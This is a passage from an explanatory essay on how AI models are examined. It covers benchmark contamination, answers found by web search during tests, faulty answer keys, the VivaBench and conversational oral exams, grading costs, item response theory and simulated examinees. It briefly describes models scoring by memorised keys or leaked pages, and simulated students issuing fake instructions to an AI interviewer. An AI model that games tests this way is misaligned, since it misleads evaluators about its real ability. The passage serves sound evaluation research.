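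Finally, a second expert answers the question without seeing the key. She might add that the patient needs vitamin K, which reverses warfarin. Whether she is right depends on the clotting test result, which the question leaves out. Under the current guide, two competent doctors would receive different marks, so the writer can either supply the result or accept both answers.

### How contamination arises and how to look for it

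Even a carefully written exam question mostly measures memory if the model saw it, with its answer, during training. This can happen by accident. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data generated within the company. Any of these sources could contain an exam question. A student might paste a practice paper into a chat, or a contractor might base a training question on a well-known exam.

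Developers try to remove test questions from the training data, but Anthropic concedes that this is "not an exact science". Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% without tools on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. The contest took place in February 2025, before the cutoff for the model's web training data, and Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the score.

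Outside researchers usually check for memorisation by rewording the items. If a model scores 92% on the published wording and 80% on reworded versions, it may have memorised some of the originals, or the new versions may be harder. To find out, researchers can give both sets to a model trained before the exam appeared and see whether its score falls as much. A small drop in the tested model's score does not prove that it had no prior exposure to the questions, because a model that has learned the substance of an answer from a discussion of the question can do equally well on both versions.

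Researchers can also test directly for memorised text. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes such a test for VivaBench, a simulated oral exam based on published medical case reports. The researchers gave each of six models the title and first sentence of a report and asked for the second sentence exactly as published. The models' sentences had little in common with the originals. The researchers read the tenth that came closest and found no exact match. The models also failed to name the journals and authors.

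This is good evidence against word-for-word memorization, but a model can be unable to reproduce a report's sentences and still have learned that the unusual combination of symptoms in it was due to Crohn's disease. When discussing how well the models diagnosed from complete case notes, Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the cases may have been in the training data.

Items written after a model's training can't have been in its training data. For instance, the Spanish specialty exams of January 2026 can't have appeared in web pages collected up to May 2025. But Anthropic gives a cutoff date only for the web data, not for the other sources. New items can also repeat old ones, because there are a limited number of ways to ask about a drug such as warfarin. And they stay new only until developers train the next model, so someone has to keep writing them, and each new set may differ in difficulty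 from the last.

None of these checks detects a developer who trains a model for a type of question without using the questions themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public examples of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but had no specific training for its successor, ARC-AGI-2. It scored 94% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles and 69% on ARC-AGI-2's. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much the training helped. But the training could have helped without any private puzzle leaking. A similar score from a model without that training would be better evidence of general reasoning.

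### Answers found during the test

An AI system with web access may find the answer to a question during the exam even if it never saw the question in training. This matters for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, because people discuss its questions online. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it with and without web search, and published the list of pages the model could not open when it had search.

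The harness removes the slashes from each web address, converts it to lower case and blocks it if it contains any of the 27 patterns on the list. Some patterns block whole sites, such as Hugging Face, where researchers share test sets, and Course Hero, where students share answers. Others block any address that contains a phrase like "last-exam". The rest block individual pages, including the paper that introduced the exam, a comment on Hacker News, a post on X and several blog articles.

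Such a list can cover only the pages that its makers know about or can describe by a pattern, so a copy of a blocked article on a new site gets through. Anthropic therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript and flag cases where the candidate seemed to have found an answer on a page about the exam. People checked only the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases as wrong, so any case that Sonnet missed kept its original mark. Eleven days after the first correction to the system card, an improved search found three more such cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

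Corrections to BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require web research, show that the choice of penalty also matters. A better search for leaks found 11 cases in a run where several copies of Claude worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and asked those questions again, and the model answered eight correctly. Marking all 11 wrong would have denied the model eight marks it could earn honestly. In a run with a single copy, Anthropic simply marked three such answers wrong. The known cases changed the scores by at most a quarter of a point, so they hardly affect any conclusion about the model, but nobody knows how many cases both searches missed.

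### Secret and public items

Keeping the questions secret protects them from most of these leaks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, uses private sets for its official scores. Secrecy is incomplete when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because testing it means sending the questions there.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the exam. Anthropic's Real-World Finance test, which covers tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and slides for investment bankers, is internal, and the company notes that no independent party has validated it. Readers can't tell whether its tasks resemble a banker's work or whether the marking is fair. Making an exam public lets anyone look for bad items, but also lets anyone train on them. A common compromise is to publish a sample and any retired items, and to let an independent auditor see the rest under a confidentiality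 agreement, though outsiders must then trust the auditor.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, add an argument for secrecy based on what developers choose to train for, rather than on memorised answers. Suppose a medical examiner has questions only on cardiology and paediatrics, but the developer knows that doctors also need psychiatry. If the examiner publishes the two subjects, a developer who cares only about the score will train for those. If the examiner keeps the list secret and draws one subject at random, a developer who thinks psychiatry might be on the list has a reason to train for it, so the examiner gets a model that is better in a subject it has no questions on.

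In the formal version, f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, and μ(f) is how much the task matters to society. A task can be a single question or an entire benchmark. The examiner wants to maximise

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ),

where the sum runs over all tasks that matter, including those that nobody has thought of. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the examiner knows only some of the tasks, no published fixed selection can guarantee the best model. With one task drawn at random, the developer maximises its expected score under π, its belief about which tasks may come up. The loss to society then satisfies

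loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π).

B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the developer's beliefs match what society needs, TV and the loss are both zero.

The bound is weak when the developer's expectations don't match the subjects' importance. Suppose four subjects matter equally, at 25% each, but the developer expects them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2. If scores run from 0 to 1, the theorem only limits the loss to 0.8, which is most of the scale. There is therefore reason to expect secret random selection to help, but little basis for estimating how much.

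A score from one random task is also very noisy. Averaging over k tasks reduces the variance of the score to about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks, so using four times as many tasks halves the standard error. But each round of testing shows the developer which tasks the examiner uses. Truong and colleagues call this leakage, and it does damage even if no answers get out. After enough rounds without a question on psychiatry, the developer will conclude that there are none and stop training for it. In their model, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N) after t rounds, where N is the number of tasks that matter. If N is 400, this fraction reaches one half after 50 rounds when each round reveals 8 tasks, and after 13 rounds when each reveals 32.

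The remedy is to keep finding gaps and adding tasks to fill them, for instance from reports of failures in use. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks they derived from 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The simulated examiner started with tasks covering four of eight skills. Without added tasks, the loss grew over the rounds, and it grew faster when the examiner revealed more tasks. With added tasks, the loss rose and then fell. The examiner did worst when it revealed many tasks and rarely added new ones. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default.

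They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks, the formula gives about two tasks per round. Drawing two benchmarks is reasonable, but two single questions would be far too few, so the advice applies mainly to examiners who can draw whole subjects. The developers in the study are also simulated and always make the best choice given their beliefs, whereas a real developer might guess from the start that the examiner has no psychiatry questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks make it harder to audit the results and hold anyone to account for them.

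### Faulty keys

Wrong keys are a good example of what an audit can find. If a share w of the keys is wrong, a candidate's expected score is

score = (1 − w)p + wq,

where p is its chance of answering an item with a sound key correctly, and q is its chance of giving exactly the wrong answer that a faulty key demands. A perfect candidate has p = 1 and q = 0. With 5% of the keys wrong, it scores 95%. A candidate that scores 98 out of 100 on such an exam must have matched at least three of the five wrong keys, which suggests that it learned the key rather than the subject.

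Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of these errors may not have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Still, they occurred even though specialists wrote the problems, and outsiders had little chance to find the mistakes because most of the problems were unpublished.

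Public items can have serious faults too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that human engineers had checked, and its key is a set of automatic tests that a correct program should pass. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

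A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score about 84%. At the time, Anthropic listed scores of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.9% for its predecessor and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the leading models were close to that limit. A model could exceed it, because a faulty test may reject one correct solution and accept another. A model that remembers the original programmer's solution will pass, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Higher scores near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memory of the solutions.

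Auditing the items that strong models fail is an efficient way to find wrong keys, because either the model or the key must be wrong. But it misses any error that a model shares with the key, since the model gets the mark and nobody checks the item. Correcting keys this way can therefore raise scores but hardly ever lower them, so a fair audit should also include a random sample of the items that models got right.

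It also matters who makes the corrections. Anthropic changed three things in GraphWalks, a test in which the candidate follows links through a very long list of connected points. It gave full marks for correctly answering that no point qualified, which was the right answer to many problems but scored zero under the suggested rule. It removed wrong entries from 24 answer keys in the shorter problems. It also reworded an instruction that some models took to mean all points up to a certain distance and others took to mean only points at exactly that distance. All three changes look right, and Anthropic published the new scoring code and wording so that others can judge them. But Anthropic developed the candidate and also chose which faults to fix, and the new scores are no longer comparable with scores under the original rules.

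### Oral examination

In a written medical question, the writer has already decided which facts matter. The question about warfarin includes the new antibiotic, while a real patient might not mention it until the doctor asks. VivaBench tests whether a candidate asks for such facts. Chiu and colleagues began with 250,294 published case reports, filtered them with software and a language model, and had clinicians review the rest, which left 990 cases.

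The candidate receives a short description of the patient. It can then ask about the patient's history and request physical examinations, after which it must give a provisional diagnosis. It can order laboratory tests and scans only after that, and once it has ordered one, it can't question the patient again. It finishes with a final diagnosis. It can take up to 20 steps, with at most ten requests for history, five for examinations, three for laboratory tests and three for scans. At each diagnosis it can name up to five conditions, with a confidence for each.

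OpenAI's GPT-4.1 plays the examiner. It matches the candidate's question to entries in a structured record of the case, and the software returns what the record contains. If a symptom isn't in the record, the answer is that the patient doesn't have it. Common tests that are missing from the record come back normal, and unusual ones come back as "not available". These rules stop the examiner from inventing results, but they can mislead the candidate, because a patient may have had a fever that the original report left out. They can also give the candidate a hint. When an unusual test returns a result, the candidate can infer that the patient's real doctors thought it worth ordering.

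For comparison, the models also diagnosed the same cases with all the information given at the start. Chiu and colleagues scored 934 cases that every model completed. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which each model's leading diagnosis was right. Strict marking requires a match with the correct diagnosis, while looser marking also accepts closely related conditions and reasonable alternatives.

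| Model | Provisional, strict | Final, strict | All information, strict | Final, looser | All information, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 35 | 69 | 75 | 93 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 32 | 63 | 74 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 23 | 61 | 71 | 93 |
| Grok 3 mini | 10 | 16 | 60 | 65 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 23 | 52 | 70 | 91 |
| Qwen 3 | 10 | 21 | 47 | 68 | 90 |

Every model did much worse when it had to gather the facts itself. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to seek information under uncertainty. The size of the gap is less certain, since for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 34 points under strict marking and 18 under looser marking. The comparison is also unequal, because in the interactive exam a model that works out the correct diagnosis from the patient's history alone, without ordering a relevant test, gets no mark for it.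 That rule may be fair in a doctor's exam, but it means that part of the gap comes from the marking.

The records of what the models did are better evidence that they stopped too early. On average, they used between 5.5 and 8.9 of the 20 steps allowed. Qwen 3 made fewer than two requests for history or examinations per patient. When Chiu and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause, it attributed 348 to poor initial hypotheses, 291 to settling on a diagnosis too soon, 90 to inadequate tests and 9 to errors in the diagnostic codes. The models also tended to become more confident in any diagnosis they kept, whether or not it was right.

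The comparison with clinicians is too small to support firm conclusions. Four clinicians gave provisional diagnoses for 14 cases and had the right one among their top three 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the six models. Each model had a single run, and all of them date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### When the examiner gives away the answer

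VivaBench's examiner only looks things up. An examiner that asks its own follow-up questions can do more, but its questions can also hint at the answer. Suppose it asks about the woman on warfarin, "Could the new antibiotic be affecting her other medicine?" A candidate that replies "Yes, it could be strengthening the warfarin" has added little, but a grader who reads only the candidate's replies would see a correct diagnosis.

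Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, encountered this problem when testing people. They built a typed oral exam for a university course on AI and divided the examiner's work between two copies of GPT-5.2. One copy, the evaluator, is hidden from the student and has the marking guide and reference answers. After each message, it updates the marks and tells the other copy, the interviewer, what to do next, such as ask for more detail. The interviewer talks to the student but can't see the guide or the answers, so a student shouldn't be able to trick it into revealing them. The division also lets each copy concentrate on one task, either marking or conversation.

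The marking guide gives less credit to students who need more help. A student who explains the set-up of the Turing test after a general question meets the criterion. One who needs to be asked who takes part meets it only partially, and one who only repeats what the interviewer said gets no credit.

To test the system, Challen and Zilles had another model, GPT-4o, play students of different abilities, as well as cheats who demanded the answers or issued fake instructions. At first the simulated weak students showed too much knowledge, because GPT-4o's training data covered the Turing test. The researchers then invented a scientific method, the Korvath Procedure, and gave each simulated student only the facts it was meant to have. An invented subject would protect an exam for AI models from contamination in the same way, but the exam would then measure how well a candidate uses the material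 it receives, not its knowledge of medicine.

All 11 simulated students got the grades that the researchers intended, and the system passed 619 automatic checks. This is weaker evidence than it appears, since Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it passed. In the course itself, the system gave the top grade to 20 of 40 graded attempts. Another model, Claude Fable 5, then read the complete transcripts and gave the top grade to only two. To test whether the choice of model explained the difference, the researchers had GPT-5.2 regrade the same transcripts. Like Claude, it agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time, but it gave exactly the same grade as Claude on 65% of the transcripts. The main cause was therefore the grading method. The original evaluator updated its marks after every message and didn't deduct enough for help that the student had already received.

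The researchers confirmed this with a new simulated student who knew everything but gave only one fact per question. By their rules it deserved the second-highest grade at most, yet it got the highest. To draw the student out, the evaluator had put terms from the reference answers into its instructions, and the interviewer passed them on. Separating the two roles therefore keeps the interviewer from seeing the answers directly, but the evaluator's instructions can still reveal them. When the evaluator graded the finished transcript instead, the same student got the third of the four grades. Challen and Zilles plan to use the running marks only to steer the conversation and to base the official grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

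In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) divided the work differently in spoken exams for 73 students at New York University. One agent checked the student's identity, another asked about the student's own project, and a third discussed a business case from the course. The agents didn't pass on what the student had said, so that a problem in one part of the conversation couldn't affect the next.

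In the first semester, the agent chose the business case from a list. In the second, ordinary code drew it at random. One lesson Ipeirotis and Rizakos take from their deployments is never to leave random choices to a language model. The same applies to the secret selection of tasks that Truong and colleagues recommend. If a model selects the tasks and favours some, a developer can learn which ones over repeated rounds and train for them.

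## What an examination costs and how far fewer questions can reduce it

Independent answer keys, reworded variants and new questions take skilled people's time, and a strong model can use a lot of computing power on a long test. These costs affect how many questions an exam has, how often researchers repeat it and whether anyone outside a large company can afford to run it. The money goes toward writing and checking questions, testing people for comparison, running the candidate, grading its answers, and replacing questions that leak or become too easy. Running the candidate is usually the main recurring cost when software can mark the answers, but grading can cost far more than everything else if a professional has to read each one.

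### A budget for GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid office work, is expensive to grade. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a legal document. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks and tested seven models on them.

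The tasks have no answer key, so an expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score depends on how often the experts prefer its work to the professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three answers per task from each model and had three experts grade each answer, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

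OpenAI valued people's time at the median US wage for each occupation. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86. A professional took 404 minutes, worth $361, to do the task. GPT-5 did it for about 76 cents, or 1/474 of that cost. The table uses these figures to price a test of 220 tasks. Its figures for drafting time and replacement rate are invented, because OpenAI published neither.

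| Part of the exam | Calculation | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the tasks | 220 × 2 hours × $47 | $21,000 | Two hours per task (invented) |
| Checking the tasks | 220 × 5 reviews × $86 | $95,000 | Checking a task takes as long as grading an answer to it |
| Human work for comparison | 220 × $361 | $79,000 | Professionals do the work specially for the test, at median wages |
| Running GPT-5 | 660 answers × $0.76 | $500 | The average cost holds for all three answers |
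| Expert grading of one model | 1,980 × $86 | $170,000 | Every comparison takes as long as an expert's first |
| Replacing tasks each year | 44 × $886 | $39,000 | A fifth of the tasks need replacing (invented) |

On these assumptions, the test costs about $195,000 to build and another $171,000 for each model tested. Grading GPT-5's answers costs about 340 times as much as producing them, and grading all seven models costs about $1.2 million. The true figures could be quite different. Grading one model would cost about $94,000 if each comparison took only an hour, but Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate what such experienced people charge, which would raise the cost. Either way, expert grading is by far the largest cost of testing another model.

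The cost of checking also cancels more than half of what companies could save by using a model for real work. Suppose a professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is worse than a professional's. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so the average cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. Having the professional do the task from the start costs $361, only 1.18 times as much.

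### Cheaper marks and cheaper items

To reduce the cost of grading, OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each pair of verdicts 1 if they matched, 0 if one favored the model's work and the other favored the professional's, and 0.5 if only one was a tie. The automated grader averaged 66% agreement with experts, while experts averaged 71% with each other.

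The automated grader's five-point loss is about a quarter of the useful range, which is at most 21 points because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access or programming languages other than Python. OpenAI recommends expert grading and offers the automated grader only as a substitute for those who can't afford it. A cheaper compromise is to pay experts to mark a sample and use their marks to correct the automated ones.

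The experts' 71% agreement rate also explains part of the cost. If two qualified people often disagree about which piece of work is better, a single verdict is weak evidence, and researchers have to pay for several. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work.

Having models write the tasks also saves money. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, July 2026) describes a synthetic counterpart to GDPval with 50 questions for each of 43 occupations. GPT-5-mini plays a worker with a given employer and job title, and an interviewer asks the worker for a prompt that saved time on some task. The interviewer first asks for a prompt that saved at least 90% of the time, because such a prompt has to cover nearly the whole task. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checks that the resulting question fits the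 job and contains everything needed to answer it. If the question fails, GPT-5-mini tries again with a smaller time saving.

Wan and colleagues estimate that writing these 2,150 questions cost less than $1,000, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval's 1,320 tasks. They calculate $566,296 for GDPval, or about $429 per task, by multiplying five reviews per task by an assumed 109 minutes per review and the average wage in each occupation. This leaves out drafting and editing. They rate their confidence in the figure as "low-to-medium" and say that it is probably a lower bound.

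All of the $566,296 therefore pays for people to check the tasks. The synthetic set saves money by having a model do the checking, which removes the safeguard of human review. Even FrontierMath, whose problems were written by specialists, needed many corrections, so questions written and checked only by models probably contain many mistakes.

The cheap synthetic set also tests less than GDPval. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has better data, because its tasks involve tools, web searches and finished products. A GDPval task might require a legal brief, while a synthetic question might require some legal research. The synthetic set also has no professional's work for comparison. A language model instead judges whether each answer is better than one from OpenAI's o3-mini, so the score can't show whether a model does the job as well as a person. The loss is smaller for ranking models.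 Within an occupation, the rank correlation between synthetic and GDPval scores averaged 0.67, and in most cases the synthetic questions predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did.

Real users are another cheap source of questions. Wan and colleagues spent about $768 searching about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for questions from particular kinds of work. When they checked 50 matches by hand, 91% were right. But they found enough questions for only 7% of the work activities in a US government database, and they estimate that an exhaustive search would reach 39% at about 300 times the cost. People don't yet ask chatbots about most kinds of work, or at least not in public data.

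### Why tests become dearer while tokens become cheaper

Running GPT-5 is a trivial part of the GDPval budget, but on tests that software can mark, running the model is often the largest expense. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so the cost of a run is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. The price has been falling quickly, but the number of tokens has been rising because many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

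Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token counts from Epoch with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They used three tests: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; a mock version of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination; and SWE-bench Verified. To find out how the price of a given score changes, they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂ t,

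where t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score). The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA-Diamond and about 12 on the mathematics test. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5, but it rests on 13 data points, and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may even have risen.

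Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score requires 100 times as many, getting the top score costs 10 times more. At the rates they found, if running this year's best model on a test costs $100, running a model with the same score next year would cost roughly $10 to $20, but running next year's best model would cost between $300 and $1,800. Examiners mostly want to test the newest models, so their costs rise.

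The upward trend is less certain than the downward one because only five to seven record-setting models per test were available for the paper's frontier analysis. Still, some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024.

Cost also matters when interpreting a score. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the apparent progress over time disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost the same to run. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, and a published score should come with the cost of the run that produced it.

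### Sharing results, sampling and repeating

Many research groups pay to run the same model on the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of more than 200,000 results and estimates that reproducing them would take hundreds of thousands of dollars in running costs alone. But sharing a result saves money only if others know how it was produced. The LLaMA 65B model has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because two groups used different harnesses, the software that runs the test. Averaged equally across the database's 31 reporting formats, only 23% of entries record the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs.

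Another common way to save money is to run only part of a test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers check new versions of more than 70 tests by comparing their results with the published ones and investigating differences of more than 5%. The volunteers should use the full test where they can, but they often run a random 10% to 20% of it, or as much as $100 will buy. Abbas and colleagues warn that running only part of a test adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. Some manual checks also have to be repeated whenever somebody changes the code.

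Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between asking more questions and asking the same ones several times. Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Evan Miller, a statistician at Anthropic. They run 100 random questions ten times to calculate w, the average variance of a model's scores on the same question, and v, the variance of its average scores across questions. Asking each question K times is enough once w/K is much smaller than v.

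Suppose w is 0.10, v is 0.15 and the test has 200 questions. With one attempt per question, the standard error of the total score is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. Four attempts per question reduce it to 3.0 points. Asking 800 questions once each costs about the same to run as asking 200 questions four times, but reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. New questions usually help more than repeats, but someone has to write them, which costs hundreds of dollars per question for a test like GDPval.

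### Item response theory

Random sampling treats all questions as equally useful. A very easy question tells an examiner almost nothing about a strong candidate, who will nearly always get it right. Item response theory makes this precise. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a candidate answers an item correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the candidate's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. Researchers usually set the scale so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group used to estimate the parameters. A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with ability, so an item with high discrimination separates candidates just above its difficulty from those just below it.

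The information in an item measures how much an answer narrows down θ. For a right-or-wrong answer, it equals the squared slope of P divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

information = a²P(1 − P).

An item provides the most information when P is 0.5, because the result is then hardest to predict. For a strong candidate with θ = 3 and items with a = 1.5, an item of difficulty 3 has P = 0.5 and provides 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 units of information. An item of difficulty 0 has P = 0.989 and provides 2.25 × 0.989 × 0.011 = 0.024 units. The harder item therefore provides about as much information as 23 of the easier ones.

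Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An examiner needs about 11 units of information to measure this candidate's ability with a standard error of 0.3. That takes 20 items of difficulty 3 or about 450 items of difficulty 0.

### An adaptive test

The examiner doesn't know the candidate's ability, so an adaptive test estimates it after each answer. Suppose all items have a = 1.5, and the examiner initially assumes that ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most informative first item then has difficulty 0. The candidate gets it right, the most probable ability rises to 0.49, and the software picks an item of about that difficulty. Another correct answer raises the estimate to 0.87. The next item has difficulty 0.87, and the candidate gets it wrong, so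 the estimate falls to 0.57. After three answers the standard error has fallen from 1 to about 0.6. After roughly 20 it will be about 0.3, and the test can stop.

Researchers first used item response theory to shorten AI benchmarks by giving every model the same smaller set of questions. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) chose 100 questions to represent the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. They could estimate a model's score on the full test from its answers to these 100, with an average error of about two percentage points. That was accurate enough to distinguish models of the time whose scores were far apart, but the scores of top models now often differ by less than this error.

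In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues made the selection adaptive. They estimated the parameters from existing results and chose each model's next question by its information, as above. They tested the method on versions of language models saved at different points in training, whose abilities vary widely. On MMLU, it gave more valid and less variable results than standard methods while using a fiftieth as many questions. By their analysis, reporting ability instead of the percentage correct improved validity, and choosing questions adaptively reduced variability. "More valid" here means that the results agreed better with other tests of the same ability, not that either set of tests predicts useful work.

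### Where the savings run out

All of this depends on knowing a and b for every item. To estimate them, researchers need question-by-question results from many different candidates, which people who run benchmarks seldom publish. Batzner and colleagues had enough data to fit a simple model to three tests. They found that questions in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were generally harder than those in GPQA-Diamond and varied more in difficulty. They conclude that GPQA-Diamond may soon be too easy for top models, while the game should keep producing hard questions.

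Item response theory saves the most on tests that are already fairly cheap, because the data it needs cost little to collect when software marks the answers and hundreds of models have already taken the test. It is hardest to use on expensive tests such as GDPval, where a saving would matter most. If 50 well-chosen tasks could replace GDPval's 220, grading a model would cost about $39,000 instead of $170,000. But GDPval's seven models are far too few to estimate two parameters for each task, and with 100 models and expert grading, calibration alone would cost about $17 million.

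Adaptive testing doesn't reduce the cost of writing questions either. It needs a large bank with plenty of items at every level of difficulty, and the items hard enough for the best models are the most expensive to write. It also tends to give similar candidates the same few informative items. If a developer can see the questions its models receive, those items will leak first, and Truong and colleagues' argument about repeated testing applies especially to them.

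More seriously, the parameters describe the candidates who supplied the data. Suppose researchers estimate that a long multiplication problem has difficulty 3 because the older models in their sample usually got it wrong. A new model that can use a calculator solves it easily. The software treats the correct answer as evidence of very high ability and selects other hard items. If several of those also involve arithmetic, the final estimate will be far too high, and the reported standard error will not reflect this error. Similarly, the estimate can be too low for a model that is weaker than its predecessors in one area.

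Many near-copies of one popular model in the sample, like those in Paquin and Jain's data, can also distort the estimates of difficulty. Examiners can check for problems by giving every new model some random items and comparing its answers with the predictions. If a model keeps failing easy items and solving hard ones, they should run the full test and estimate the parameters again.

Random items are also useful because an adaptive test soon stops giving easy questions to a strong candidate. That is efficient for measuring average ability but bad for finding rare, serious failures. A medical model that handles difficult diagnoses well might occasionally recommend a tenfold overdose of a common drug. To measure how often this happens, an examiner has to ask many easy questions about doses, even though each one carries little information about θ.

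### Models as stand-ins for human test takers

To compare an AI system with people, researchers need to know how hard each question is for people, and recruiting enough of them is slow and expensive. Researchers could instead have language models play the test takers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at between one cent and $14 per 100 simulated students, depending on the model.

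Each of eight model set-ups produced answers for 536 simulated students on a 15-item test of subtracting fractions. The same number of American middle-school students had taken the test decades earlier. At first, the instructions told the model only to act as an experienced teacher and predict what a typical student would write.

The simulated students were much too alike, and those from the strongest models also scored much too high. The real students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five patterns, and 64% of its simulated students got everything right. With Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, the rank correlation between estimated and real item difficulty was only 0.24, and the estimates were about six units too low. In the formula above, making an item six units easier raises a student's chance of success from 50% to 99.8%.

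Zhou and colleagues then described a particular student in each prompt, stating which of five skills the student had mastered, such as borrowing from a whole number. When all combinations of skills were equally likely, the correlation for Gemini 3.0 Flash rose to 0.86, and the typical error in difficulty fell from 6.3 units to 1.3. When the mix of skills matched that of the real students, the correlation reached 0.90 and the error fell to 0.9. An error of 0.9 units is still enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 71%.

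The best result also relied on information that a test maker wouldn't have for a new exam. Zhou and colleagues estimated the mix of skills from the same 536 students whose results they were trying to reproduce, and they describe the result as an upper bound. The test is public and well known, so the models may have seen it in training. Some models did poorly even with the descriptions. Mistral Small 3.2 still had an error of 3.5 units, and Qwen 3.5 27B scored only about as well as the average real student when told to play students who had mastered all five skills.

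Larger tests point to the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Brant, Kühn and Pang, in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil. They also report that strong models told to play weaker students often still answer nearly everything correctly.

Simulated students could still help test makers discard bad items before they pay people to try the rest, and Zhou and colleagues recommend using them to supplement human data. Simulated students are much less suitable for comparing AI candidates with people. If models had supplied the "human" results for the Spanish specialty exams, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón might never have noticed that different items are hard for people and for models.

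## Using a model as the grader

When a model marks the answers, its mistakes become part of the candidate's score. Researchers can estimate the distortion by comparing some of the model's marks with reference marks. They can then correct the score, but the correction saves little human work when the candidate is at least as good as the grader, which is when help is most needed.

### Ways to mark an answer

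Examiners mark answers in roughly five ways.

| Method | How it works | Where judgement comes in |
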